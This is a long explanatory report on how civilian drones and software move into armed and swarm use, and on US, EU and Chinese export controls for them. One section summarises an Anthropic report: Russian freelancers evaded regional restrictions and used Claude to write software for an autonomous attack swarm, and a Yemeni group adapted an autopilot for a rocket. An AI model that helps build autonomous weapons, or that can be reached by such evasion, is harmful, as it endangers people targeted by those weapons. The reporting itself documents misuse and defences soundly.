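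Jamming therefore increased demand for both autonomy and cables, and cables have so far been more popular, at least in the National Guard. Responsible Statecraft calls them a "devolution" of drone technology. Because cables keep a person in control until impact, defences against drones do not necessarily lead to drones that steer themselves.

Autonomy would be useful even without jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and a delay in the video makes a moving vehicle hard to hit. Skilled pilots are scarce, and CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use autonomous features in half an hour to a day. Controlling a drone by cable prevents hills from blocking the signal, but each drone still needs a pilot. *Stronger together* (2026) reports that even a small drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it. This shortage of people, more than jamming, drives efforts to make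 drones coordinate with each other.

### Is "creep" the right word?

Most of the change in Ukraine is better described as wartime adaptation than as function creep, which Koops describes as a change of kind that people fail to notice. The change came in small steps, but it happened quickly and openly. Zagorodnyuk describes soldiers and engineers deliberately altering designs within months, weeks or sometimes days to stay ahead of the enemy. In June 2024 Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, planned its steps in advance. It gave CSIS a five-stage plan that begins with terminal guidance and ends with automated take-off and landing.

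The word fits better for people further from the fighting. Short did not foresee that ArduPilot would guide attacks on air bases, and had no decision to make when it did. Skydio made its own choices, but each looks like a small step from the one before. Software that follows a cyclist and software that follows a lorry both need to pick out a moving object and keep it in view.

"Creep" also describes a change in who decides to attack. At first a pilot steers the drone all the way to the target, then only selects the target, and may later just approve one that the software has found. CSIS found that people still made the decision to attack, but the Combating Terrorism Center reports that some makers already produce systems that can find, select and attack targets without a person. Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS examined the subject. Without one, developers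 could move from software that helps a pilot to software that replaces the pilot's judgement, with no clear point at which anyone had to object.

Some steps would have been easier to stop than others. Nobody could have kept soldiers from looking through an ordinary drone's camera, and developers could not take back every copy of an autopilot program once they had published it. Longer range sometimes depends on a service that its provider can cut off. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service, on long-range drones. Cable-guided drones depend on a supply of cable, about 90 per cent of it Chinese, and the price of cable held back the Ukrainian version of 2022. Terminal guidance is harder to block, because The Fourth Law's add-on costs only $50 to $100 and developers can build on public software. Stopping any of these steps for both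 sides would also have weakened Ukraine's defence.

Military capabilities can also move into civilian use. The white paper on software-defined defence gives examples such as drones that search a wide area and communications that keep working when the normal network fails, both useful after a disaster.

Most civilian fleets have probably never moved towards armed use, though nobody has counted them. The first batch of farm drones that Myanmar's army bought equals less than 1 per cent of the number of DJI agricultural drones that farmers were using in late 2024. A crop sprayer already has the first three capabilities in the sequence, or something close to them, but a farmer in peacetime has no reason to add the rest. By contrast, Ukraine imports light camera drones from China in huge numbers, and OSW says soldiers most often use this class for reconnaissance or for carrying small explosives.

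## Have civilian swarms themselves been armed?

Developers built the best-documented armed swarms of 2025 and 2026 for war from the start, though some of the software began in civilian research. Most civilian fleets are not swarms. *Innovation From Above* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes groups of drones that monitor building sites, inspect offshore wind farms and look for disaster survivors. A central system has generally controlled such groups over the mobile phone network. Fraunhofer's engineers are now working on a version without central control, because it is less open to interference. Armies also want drones that work without central control, because they face deliberate jamming.

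### Which "swarm" attacks involved a swarm?

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched drones from lorries parked near several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres apart. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 117 drones took part in the attack, Operation Spider's Web, and that each had its own pilot. That makes them massed drones, although many reports called them a swarm. People coordinated the attack during about a year and a half of preparation. The security service said that some drones lost their signal and finished the flight under software control along a planned route. Those drones flew autonomously as individuals, but nothing in the Ukrainian account suggests that the drones adjusted to one another.

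Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that the attack hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Russia no longer makes some of the bombers involved, so even by the lower estimate the attackers caused a serious loss without a swarm.

Russia's night attacks on Ukrainian cities usually involve more shared planning but still no swarm. Planners send hundreds of Shahed-type drones on routes that converge on one place, but if air defences shoot down half of them, most of the others carry on as before.

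The clearest case of drones adjusting to one another in combat is Ukraine's use of software from Swarmer, a US-based company with Ukrainian roots. A person sets the target, and the drones coordinate to determine which attacks first. Fink and Westlake (2026) explain in *NATO Drones* that such software helps choose the drone for the next task by its location, payload and chances of survival. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that one Ukrainian unit had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown as many as eight together.

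Fink and Westlake, who develop these systems, write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, or over 100 a day. The figure is probably weak evidence about swarms, because "supported" could include missions in which a single drone used the software to navigate.

Writers also disagree about how common swarms have become. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls them a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine, while TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* says true military swarming is largely unproven in combat. Both descriptions are defensible if the first refers to groups of three drones and the second to groups of dozens or hundreds.

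Swarmer's founders set up the company in 2023 to serve Ukraine's war effort, so its product did not begin as a civilian swarm. The software may now spread from military to civilian uses. In June 2026 Swarmer and the American drone maker Powerus agreed to study combining their systems for defence, infrastructure protection and border security. Janes reports that the agreement does not commit either company to production. Longo worried that rescue swarms would end up at borders, but this technology would come there from the battlefield.

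### From a student project to armed swarms

In 2008 Lorenz Meier, a master's student at ETH Zurich, wanted to make a drone fly itself using a camera. The small computers and software this required did not exist, so Meier recruited 14 fellow students to help build them, according to Auterion, the company Meier later co-founded. Meier's biography on the conference site Sched lists first place in an indoor flying competition in 2009. The students called their project Pixhawk, which is still the name of the autopilot hardware.

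They released their work under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use and change it, including in products for sale. The Dronecode Foundation, which supports the project, dates the PX4 autopilot software to 2011. Intel, Sony and Yuneec later used it in consumer and commercial drones, according to Science|Business' *ETH Zurich spin-out Auterion raises $10M to disrupt the drone industry*. Amazon's drone delivery programme gave Meier a fellowship in 2014.

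Meier founded Auterion in 2017. It first planned to sell commercial drone operators a secure, standardised operating system built on PX4, and it raised $10 million to do so. In September 2025 it raised another $130 million to speed up the use of AI-powered swarms in military operations. DroneXL (2025) reported that the deal valued the company at more than $600 million.

Auterion's first large contribution to the war in Ukraine was 33,000 kits that add terminal guidance to individual drones. The Pentagon paid for them under a $50 million contract, at about $1,500 each. In the same month as the funding, the company launched Nemyx, which coordinates drones from different manufacturers. Auterion (2025) said that any compatible drone could join a swarm through a software upgrade. "Compatible" means that the drone runs Auterion's own operating system, so not every hobby drone with PX4 qualifies.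 Still, an army could buy drones that each fly alone and make them a swarm later without changing the hardware, so an inspector who examined them on delivery would not find the swarm function.

A series of demonstrations followed:

- In Hawaii, Auterion's team added the software to small quadcopters during a US Army exercise. Kirkendall (2025), in *How Auterion’s Nemyx Accelerated Swarming in Days at JPMRC*, a company account, puts the integration at 24 hours.
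- In Germany in December 2025, Auterion coordinated eight FPV drones and two fixed-wing aircraft, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The target was an inflatable tank, as Army Recognition's *Auterion’s AI-Guided Swarm Drone Strike Test Signals the Future Battlefield* describes.
- At a military range in Florida on 13 January 2026, one operator sent three armed drones against three separate targets and destroyed all three.

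In the Florida test, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the attack. The software navigated, kept the drones in formation, prevented them from colliding, and steered the final approach. Auterion (2026) called the test a global first for a company working with small, expendable drones under live fire. The claim is narrow, because Ukrainian soldiers had already used Swarmer's software in combat.

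It is also unclear how much the three drones adjusted to one another. Keeping formation takes some adjustment, but a drone with its own target could carry out its assignment without adjusting to the others. A more demanding test would be to remove one drone in flight and see whether another took over its target.

Evidence of Auterion's swarms in combat is weaker still. Online.UA's *Experts declare "turning point" on the battlefield* summarises a 2025 Financial Times article in which experts saw AI drone swarms as a turning point in the war, and notes that troops had not yet tried Auterion's software at the front. In April 2026 an Auterion representative told Janes that thousands of drones planned with the Ukrainian firm Airlogix would be able to use Nemyx. *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026) reports that by September the two companies had begun producing more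 than 5,000 long-range attack drones near Munich. Germany is paying for the order, which is due to be finished in mid-2027. Industry sources put its price at about €300 million, or up to €60,000 per drone. This is evidence of a large supply of drones that could swarm, but not that any have done so in battle.

Meier went from a student project to a military swarm product in 17 years, mostly through open business decisions. The volunteers and companies that improved PX4 for mapping or filming had no say in Auterion's move into defence. But PX4 mainly keeps each drone stable and on course. Auterion later added the coordination and the guidance to a target, with military customers in mind.

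### What have civilian fleet companies sold?

Scaleout, a Swedish company, began in 2018 at Uppsala University by putting machine learning into lorries and commercial fleets. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it applied the same approach to war, according to Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026). It now promotes one system to both commercial and military customers. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* shows the names of the lorry maker Scania, NATO, and the arms companies Saab and BAE Systems together.

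The system uses federated learning. Each vehicle or base trains a copy of an AI model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. A central program combines these changes and sends the improved model back to every vehicle and base. A haulage company may like this because its raw data stay private. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a military use of nearly the same method, in which a battalion that meets an unfamiliar kind of camouflage improves recognition for every other unit without releasing its field data.

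Scaleout is a confirmed case of fleet technology moving into armed drones, but the fleet was not a swarm, because its lorries contributed to the same model without adjusting to one another on the road. In February 2026 Scaleout still described swarm coordination as the next step.

The American delivery company Zipline flew simulated medical supplies in military exercises in Australia in 2019. That put a civilian delivery fleet to military use, but the aircraft were unarmed and did not need to coordinate as a swarm.

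Light-show companies can launch hundreds of drones without collisions, which an army might find useful, but software for flying fixed paths can be written without object detection or resistance to jamming. Farm fleets are technically closer to what armies want, because dividing a field among sprayers is similar to dividing a search area among scouts. That similarity suggests where to look for future military sales, but it is not evidence that a company has made one.

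### Programming a swarm with general-purpose AI

A developer can also write swarm software with the help of an AI model meant for ordinary work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, describes a small team in Russia that did so. Anthropic believes they were freelancers with links to a regional university who did both civilian and military jobs. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

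The project began in mid-May 2026. The team wanted a swarm of FPV attack drones that could share information, keep coordinating after losses and steer themselves to their targets. They used Claude to write and test most of the core software, and trained an image-recognition model on combat footage from Ukraine to tell "enemy" from "friendly". Anthropic found that the design allowed the drones to select targets, including people, and attack without a human decision.

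The freelancers tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report that they flew an armed swarm. They said Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry, had funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this.

Claude is not available in Russia, and the team had hidden their location by routing their traffic through rented servers. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to them, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and introduced new filters for weapons development. The ban could not remove code the team had already saved, so it may have slowed the project without ending it.

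It is hard to say how much Claude helped. Anthropic says that the groups in its weapons cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. But Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that a year earlier the models "just wouldn't be as good" at improving drone or missile software. The main change may be that such work needs fewer people. A few freelancers attempted a project whose vision, navigation and coordination software would normally need several specialists.

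Anthropic's report describes two other ways drone software can spread. A group in Yemen used Claude to adapt an open-source autopilot for a guided rocket, whose field test appears to have failed. Hackers Anthropic links to Russian espionage stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. Encrypting the software on finished drones gives less protection against this kind of theft.

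The American government has openly invited AI companies to work on swarms. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a six-month contest, with $100 million in prizes, for software that lets a commander direct a swarm by voice. Its innovation unit runs the contest with a group under US Special Operations Command, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. The companies have drawn their limits in different places:

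- SpaceX and xAI entered together, and xAI is working on the whole project, according to The Decoder.
- OpenAI joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that its model would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in flying the swarm, integrating weapons or targeting (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026)).
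- Google withdrew on 11 February, after its proposal had succeeded. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).
- Anthropic submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports. It wanted guarantees that nobody would use them in autonomous weapons without human oversight.

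OpenAI's limit is clear as written but less clear in operation. If the model misinterprets a spoken place name, the swarm may go to the wrong village, even though the model is not permitted to choose targets. The consequences depend on whether a person checks the instruction before the drones act on it.

### How many people does a swarm save?

A brigade that wants to fly 100 drones at once needs 100 pilots if each can handle one drone, 20 if each can handle five, and one if a single pilot can handle all 100. For an army short of trained pilots, even five drones per pilot would be a large gain.

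Pilots are only part of the crew, however. The Wall Street Journal reported that a three-drone mission with Swarmer's software took three people (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of nine. At that rate, 100 drones would need about 100 people rather than 300, which is a big saving but much smaller than "one operator per hundred" implies. Somebody also has to charge the batteries, carry the drones forward and launch them.

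The highest ratios come from trials and manufacturers rather than from combat.

| System | Drones controlled together | What people decide | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer in Ukraine | Usually three, at most eight reported in 2025 | The target | Combat |
| Auterion in Florida | Three | The objectives and whether to attack | Live-fire test |
| Ukrainian developers' trials | Several dozen | The target and whether to attack | Trial for the defence ministry |
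| Saab | Up to 100 | The scouting mission | Manufacturer's stated capacity |

Militarnyi's *Sweden tests drone swarm technology* gives the figures for the Ukrainian trials, in which seven teams took part. Saab's figure, reported in heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab*, applies to reconnaissance drones. The video of Saab's system showed a smaller swarm of 10 quadcopters sending pictures to soldiers from above a forest, according to Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops*. Meier told Biggs in an interview that Auterion had demonstrated a swarm of 22 drones with the US Marine Corps, but one person may not have controlled all of them.

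Scouting is easier to automate than attacking because a drone that photographs the wrong building can take another picture. In an attack, the operator's attention limits how many drones they can handle. If checking each drone's target takes 30 seconds, five drones require two and a half minutes and a hundred require 50 minutes, which is longer than many small attack drones can fly. The operator must then check each target less carefully, approve whole groups of targets at once, or let software choose. A high ratio of drones to operators can therefore weaken human control even if the rules still require a person to approve every attack.

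### What still limits swarms, and who chooses the target?

Drones in a swarm have to exchange messages, and an enemy can jam the links between them as well as the link to the operator. Scaleout handles this by having each drone store what it has seen and pass it on when the connection returns. The drones can keep working in the meantime, but with older and less complete information, so two of them might go after the same vehicle because neither has heard from the other.

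Poor information is a problem even when every link works. Fink and Westlake warn that autonomy can speed up the consequences of unreliable intelligence, and that a drone that navigates perfectly but hits the wrong target has failed. Recognition software also makes mistakes. Scaleout found that heavy fog and snow-covered ground challenged its models, and says camouflage or new kinds of target will make a fixed model less accurate over time. In a swarm, one drone's misidentification can spread to the rest.

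In January 2026, at a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, a small drone with Scaleout's software found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The test, which attracted attention that September, involved only one drone, but it went further than most in letting software choose a target.

People set the mission, started it and kept a pilot on standby who never had to step in, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), although some headlines suggested that people had no part in the test. Amir (2026) also points out in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. Scaleout says that the drone needed no outside connection to pursue its target, but InternetUA reports that a connection remained open throughout. The test was therefore good evidence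 that the software could choose and attack a target within set limits, but it did not examine what happens when a drone makes a bad choice and nobody can call it back.

Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, could already pick its own targets. It can search for radar transmitters and attack them without being given their positions at launch. But it finds a radar by the signal the radar emits, whereas a camera-guided weapon has to tell one vehicle from another by appearance.

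Fink and Westlake report that a person confirms the particular target in Swarmer's system. In Karlskoga, people chose the area and the priorities, and the software chose the vehicle. That difference mattered little on a range where the organisers had set out the targets themselves, but it would matter much more on a road near Kherson, where soldiers and civilians drive the same kinds of car.

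## Can export controls keep civilian drones out of armed use?

An army that wants Auterion's swarm software or a batch of crop sprayers often has to buy them abroad. Export controls are laws that require the seller to get a licence before goods, software or technical plans leave the country. They suit cases where a company sells openly to a foreign army, but do far less to stop someone from buying a drone in a local shop and converting it.

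### Two kinds of control and two regimes

A list-based control applies to goods with stated technical features, whoever buys them. If the list includes drones that fly for four hours, the sale of one needs a licence whether the buyer is an army or a university that wants to count seals. An end-use control applies depending on the buyer or the intended use. It restricts the sale of a small camera drone only if the customer is, for example, Myanmar's army. Customs officers can check a drone's flight time against a list, but an end-use control depends on the seller knowing and disclosing who the real customer is.

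Most countries' export-control lists for drones draw on two international regimes. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 members, keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Its entry for civilian drones covers those designed to fly beyond the operator's sight if they can stay up for an hour, or for half an hour if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour (25 knots).

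Seven countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, a common policy on missile exports, in April 1987, according to a 2013 US rule in the Federal Register. It also covers drones, since they can deliver warheads. Its strictest controls apply to drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Members should normally refuse export licences for these drones, which the Stimson Center's *UAV Export Controls* calls a "presumption of denial". Drones that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller load also need a licence, but members grant it more freely.

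Neither regime is a treaty. *Export Control Reform for the Unmanned Industry* calls the missile regime a "voluntary association", and each member makes its own licensing decisions. Both regimes change their lists by consensus, so Russia, a member of both, can block a change aimed at its own purchases. China, the main supplier of multirotors, is not a member of either regime.

### Why sprayers with large tanks need a licence

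The missile regime's founders were worried about nuclear weapons, and the 500-kilogram threshold roughly matches the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. In 1993 the members extended the regime to chemical and biological weapons. Weight and range are poor guides to danger for these weapons, because even a small machine that flies only a few kilometres could spread them evenly over a field. The regime therefore separately controls drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight and carry a spraying system holding more than 20 litres. Japan's government used the same reasoning against Yamaha when it pointed to the tanks on the company's helicopters.

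The US version of the test uses a 20-litre threshold without explaining how the regime's members chose it. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because 21 litres of a poison is hardly more dangerous than 19. This one is also outdated, since many ordinary crop drones now carry 40 litres or more.

Fighters in Myanmar used farm drones to drop bombs, and the drones were useful because they could lift heavy loads. The missile regime's rules barely address that ability. A cargo drone that can carry 40 kilograms for ten kilometres falls far below the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometre thresholds and has no spray tank, so the rules do not cover it. A crop sprayer with the same frame and motors needs a licence because its tank could spray chemical or biological agents, which has not happened in any of the recent conflicts where fighters have armed such drones.

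### What the United States changed in 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security manages the American list of dual-use goods. Until January 2026, its main entry for civilian drones, 9A012, used the Wassenaar thresholds, and exporters needed a licence to send the drones it covered anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), an interim rule issued in January, let exporters send drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence. It also created an exception for exports of longer-range cargo drones and large spraying drones to close allies. The exception does not cover drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and exporters who use it must notify and report to the government.

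The final rule took effect on 13 August. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the wind test. The same threshold applies to related software and technical plans. The table shows how the two rules applied to a wind-resistant mapping drone that flies for 45 minutes and has no sensitive sensors.

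| Buyer | Before January 2026 | From January | From August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor in Australia | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Surveyor in Germany | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| Surveyor in Brazil | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Myanmar's army | Licence | Licence | Licence |

Drones with short endurance still need a licence for most countries if they carry certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation units, according to Fox's *BIS Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) explains that the government feared buyers would order a cheap drone to remove its expensive sensor.

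The 300-kilometre rule also remains. A drone that flies for less than three hours can cover that distance only if it averages more than 100 kilometres an hour. Few multirotors are that fast, but some fixed-wing drones are, so the longer endurance limit helps makers of multirotors most.

The August rule also tightened some controls. According to the law firm WSGR, entry 9A012 now covers drones that can fly beyond the pilot's sight, even if they are too weak to meet the old thresholds. These drones still need no licence for most destinations. But the bureau added the entry's drones with less than three hours' endurance to its list for military end-use checks, so a seller must now make sure that even a 20-minute drone is not going to the armed forces of China, Myanmar, Cambodia, Iraq, Nicaragua or Venezuela. Russia, Belarus and several other countries face broader restrictions.

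The bureau also explained when it may treat a drone as military. According to Steptoe, another law firm, exporters should review a drone for the stricter entry 9A610 if its maker has added "at least one feature or capability", even a minor one, for a military customer that it would not include for civilian ones. The review does not automatically make the drone military, because the exporter still has to apply the legal definition of "specially designed". The bureau added that it would probably count certain drones capable of military reconnaissance as military, but it did not specify how these differ from the camera drones that soldiers buy in shops.

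This guidance fits the way civilian companies have moved into defence. Skydio, for example, adapted its tracking software to recognise military targets, a change that would now call for a review. The guidance does not cover an army that buys standard crop sprayers and arms them itself, because the maker has not added any military feature.

### Was the easing justified?

DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026) summarises the US government's finding that the know-how behind drones with an endurance of an hour or more is widespread, taught openly in universities and available in open-source communities. The government therefore argued that the old controls were no longer effective and mainly burdened American companies.

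The government also wanted to help American drone makers sell abroad and to protect them at home. Both rules carried out a presidential order called "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", and on the day the second took effect the president announced tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported drones and parts. The government therefore had reasons to ease the controls even if they had been working, though its claim about availability may still be right.

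The claim is strong for drones that fly for less than an hour. Anyone can buy a DJI camera drone that can fly for most of an hour. American models have also been much more expensive, so a foreign militia had little reason to choose one.

The claim supports the new threshold less well. Consumer multirotors fly for far less than three hours, and a finding that many people know how to build drones that fly for "60-plus" minutes does not explain why the bureau chose three hours rather than two. Longer endurance has military value because a scout drone that can circle for two and a half hours needs fewer replacements and can wait for a target to appear.

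Critics can also argue that when officials stop requiring licences, they lose the chance to review a sale before the drone leaves. An end-use check leaves most of that work to the seller. The sellers who shipped drone parts to the Islamic State's buyers in Turkey apparently noticed nothing, and the military end-use check doesn't apply to Turkey. Other American rules forbid sales to terrorist groups, but they too help only if somebody recognises the customer.

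As long as the old thresholds on the Wassenaar list stand, German or Japanese exporters may need a licence for a drone that an American competitor can ship freely. Their governments will then face pressure to ease their rules, and the United States will be in a weaker position to ask other countries for restraint.

The controls that the bureau lifted in January may have affected little trade. The bureau expected the change to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year. That figure understates the burden, since it leaves out sales that companies never attempted because of the paperwork, but it also suggests that officials were not stopping a large flow of drones. No comparable estimate is available for the August change, which affects more countries and more capable drones. The easing looks sensible for drones that fly for less than an hour, but the government has not made as good a case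 for those that fly for two or three hours.

### How the US Munitions List treats swarming

Entry 9A012 has no test for whether drones can work together. The State Department's separate and much stricter US Munitions List covers aircraft in Category VIII, and paragraph (h)(12) of that category deals with swarming. Its wording determines whether the law treats a civilian fleet as ordinary goods or as military equipment. This analysis uses the text in eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* as of July 2026.

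The paragraph covers "flight control systems and vehicle management systems with swarming capability", so it applies to the system that controls the drones rather than to their frames or motors. Another paragraph covers technical data, which includes related software. A complete drone can also come under the list, because paragraph (a)(5) covers drones "specially designed to incorporate a defense article", and a swarming controller counts as one. If a company designs a mapping drone around such a controller, the whole drone may legally be a munition.

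The word "capability" makes the customer's purpose almost irrelevant. Under the 2013 rule in the Federal Register, an item's intended civilian or military use is not by itself a factor in deciding whether it belongs on the list. Many entries cover only parts "specially designed" for military products, and companies can exclude parts from that definition if they can show they developed them for both markets. Paragraph (h)(12) does not use the phrase "specially designed", so the developer of a rescue swarm cannot rely on that exclusion.

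The definition of swarming follows in brackets. It begins with "i.e.", so it sets the limits of the term rather than giving examples. The drones must "operate autonomously (without human input) to interact with each other". This probably means that they must manage their interaction without a person's help. If any human instruction took a fleet outside the definition, the paragraph would cover almost nothing, because someone always chooses the field to spray or the area to search.

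On that reading, light-show drones on fixed paths are not covered because they do not interact. A fleet that takes new routes from a computer at the edge of the field is harder to classify, because each drone responds to what the others have done, but only through the computer. The fleets Zhou and Hunt propose would follow a central plan and switch to swarming when communication fails. They would probably be covered, because they would have the capability to swarm even when they were not using it.

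The drones must interact to "avoid collisions, fly in formations" and be "capable of adapting in real-time to changes in operational/threat environment". The word "and" suggests that a fleet has to do all three, so software that only prevents collisions would not be enough. The list does not define "formations", so it is unclear whether ten sprayers flying along parallel strips would count as one.

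The slash in "operational/threat" is harder to interpret. If it means "or", adapting to a dead motor or a sudden storm could be enough, and many civilian fleets would qualify. If it means "and", only fleets that also respond to an enemy would qualify. The first reading is more likely, because paragraph (h)(8) already covers flight controls that respond to hostile threats, and "operational" would add little under the second reading.

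The definition ends with an alternative, "or, if weaponized, coordinate targeting". Armed drones that divide targets among themselves meet this test, though it is unclear whether they must also fly in formation. This uncertainty matters less because other entries also cover armed drones. An unarmed fleet that divides patches of weeds among its drones does not meet this part of the definition, even if its software would work in much the same way with targets.

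In 2016 a commenter asked the State Department to exclude commercial collision-avoidance systems from an export control entry covering drones. According to the Federal Register (2016), the department refused because the entry also required drones to "stay together", and nobody had shown it a commercial system that could both avoid collisions and keep drones together. By July 2026 the entry was longer. It no longer required drones to stay together, and it referred to autonomy, formations and adaptation.

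The change therefore came between November 2016 and July 2026, but its exact date is unclear. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final version of a wider revision, discusses several changes to the aircraft category but does not mention swarming. The interim version, published in January 2025, does not mention it either, so the new wording probably came from a different rule.

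The 2016 argument is less convincing now in any case, because engineers describe display drones that share data with their neighbours to form a shape, and Fraunhofer is developing civilian groups of drones that work without central control. The department could still argue that such systems give an army an important advantage. In August 2025 it kept some large underwater robots on the list because buyers could easily turn them into weapons, even though oceanographers and oil companies use them. But it also created a licence exemption for certain activities with those robots, and it could do the same for civilian swarms.

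### Where five machines fall

The table applies the American rules to five civilian machines, assuming that nobody has armed them or added a feature for a military customer.

| Machine | Likely treatment since August 2026 | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Hobby quadcopter flown in sight | Minimal controls if it cannot fly beyond the pilot's sight | Whether its design lets it fly farther than its owner does |
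| 45-minute mapping drone | No licence for most countries, but a military end-use check for some | Whether its camera or navigation unit is on the sensitive list |
| Four-hour mapping drone | Licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the UK, unless an exception applies | Whether it can also fly 300 kilometres |
| 40-litre sprayer | Licence for nearly every country, with an exception for close allies | Very little |
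| Fleet that replans together in flight | Munitions List, if the drones coordinate among themselves | Whether a central computer, or flying without a formation, takes it off the list |

Entry 9A012 applies to drones "designed to have controlled flight" beyond the operator's natural vision, meaning unaided sight. A hobby quadcopter that sends pictures back over several kilometres can fly out of sight, even if its owner obeys the law and keeps it in view. Most camera drones therefore belong in the same group as the 45-minute mapping drone, and FPV racing drones probably do too, because their pilots steer by the camera.

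Law firms describe the rule for the four-hour drone slightly differently. DLA Piper writes as if a civilian drone must have both a three-hour endurance and a 300-kilometre range to remain subject to the stricter controls. Arnold & Porter, WSGR and Steptoe treat three hours' endurance as enough on its own and range as a separate reason for control, which matches the structure of the entry. A four-hour drone reaches 300 kilometres if it averages 75 kilometres an hour, so many fixed-wing models will meet both tests.

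The fleet faces the largest change in export requirements. If ten drones that can each fly for 45 minutes take new routes from a central computer, and if that keeps them off the Munitions List, their maker can ship them to Brazil without a licence. If the drones instead settle the routes among themselves, the maker may need the State Department's approval to export them as military equipment. A cautious company might keep its civilian fleets centrally controlled for that reason alone, even where a swarm would be more reliable for rescuers. The company can be sure only by asking the department for a ruling on its product.

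### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

American rules do not cover most civilian drones, because most come from China. Since September 2023 China has required licences to export certain drones and parts such as engines, thermal cameras, lasers and radio equipment. It also forbade exporters to supply other civilian drones if they knew the buyer wanted them for military purposes. A year later it revised its list of controlled items and ended a temporary control on some consumer models, but kept the ban on knowingly supplying drones for military use.

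On paper, China's combination of controls covers more than the American rules, since the end-use ban applies to every civilian drone and every destination. But in 2024 Ukraine was still importing Chinese light drones in huge numbers. Either the sellers did not know who would use them or nobody required them to find out. The controls have also followed Chinese policy. In Myanmar, they hindered the resistance groups while the army could still order drones in bulk.

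In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They include technologies involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). "Agents" usually refers to AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer, so it is unclear whether the term covers the software in a drone swarm. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. If the controls do cover swarms, much of the published research on coordinating them would still be exempt, but a company's private targeting or coordination software might not be.

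Every European Union member state applies a common list of dual-use goods. Its drone and sprayer entries follow the two regimes, so the 2025 edition kept the half-hour, one-hour and wind tests that the United States has since dropped. Unlike the American list, it has no entry for civilian swarming. A European swarm developer therefore has to check whether each drone meets the ordinary thresholds and whether the system is specially designed for military use, which would put it on a military list.

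The EU's end-use control has a gap for finished civilian drones. For exports to countries under an arms embargo, it covers goods that a buyer will build into a weapon or use to produce one. That description fits motors shipped to an attack-drone factory better than a camera drone that soldiers will fly unmodified. Sanctions fill the gap for Russia, to which the EU bans drone exports outright, but not for every embargoed country.

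The United Kingdom inherited the EU's list and likewise has no separate entry for civilian swarms. In 2022 it widened its end-use control so that the government can require a licence for unlisted goods going to the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed country, and it added China to the countries covered. This control deals more directly with finished camera drones. But it applies only once the government has told the exporter about its concern, so officials have to learn of the sale first.

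### What diversion shows

Diversion occurs when goods reach a user or use that the seller or government did not approve. The best evidence of it concerns parts for military drones. In 2022 Conflict Armament Research examined Iranian drones that Russia had used in Ukraine and found components from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. Most came from American companies, even though Iran had been under heavy sanctions for years. Many of the components were ordinary electronics that distributors sell in large numbers, so the manufacturers often could not have known where they would end up.

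Prosecutors catch some of the people involved. In one American case, a group working through companies in Brooklyn sent about 300 shipments of electronics towards Russia before the arrests, and some of the parts turned up in Russian weapons in Ukraine. A court sentenced one of the organisers to 40 months in prison in January 2025. The law can punish a smuggling network and end its work, but in this case it did not recover the parts that had already reached Russia. Yamaha's small fine also came years after its first helicopters had reached China.

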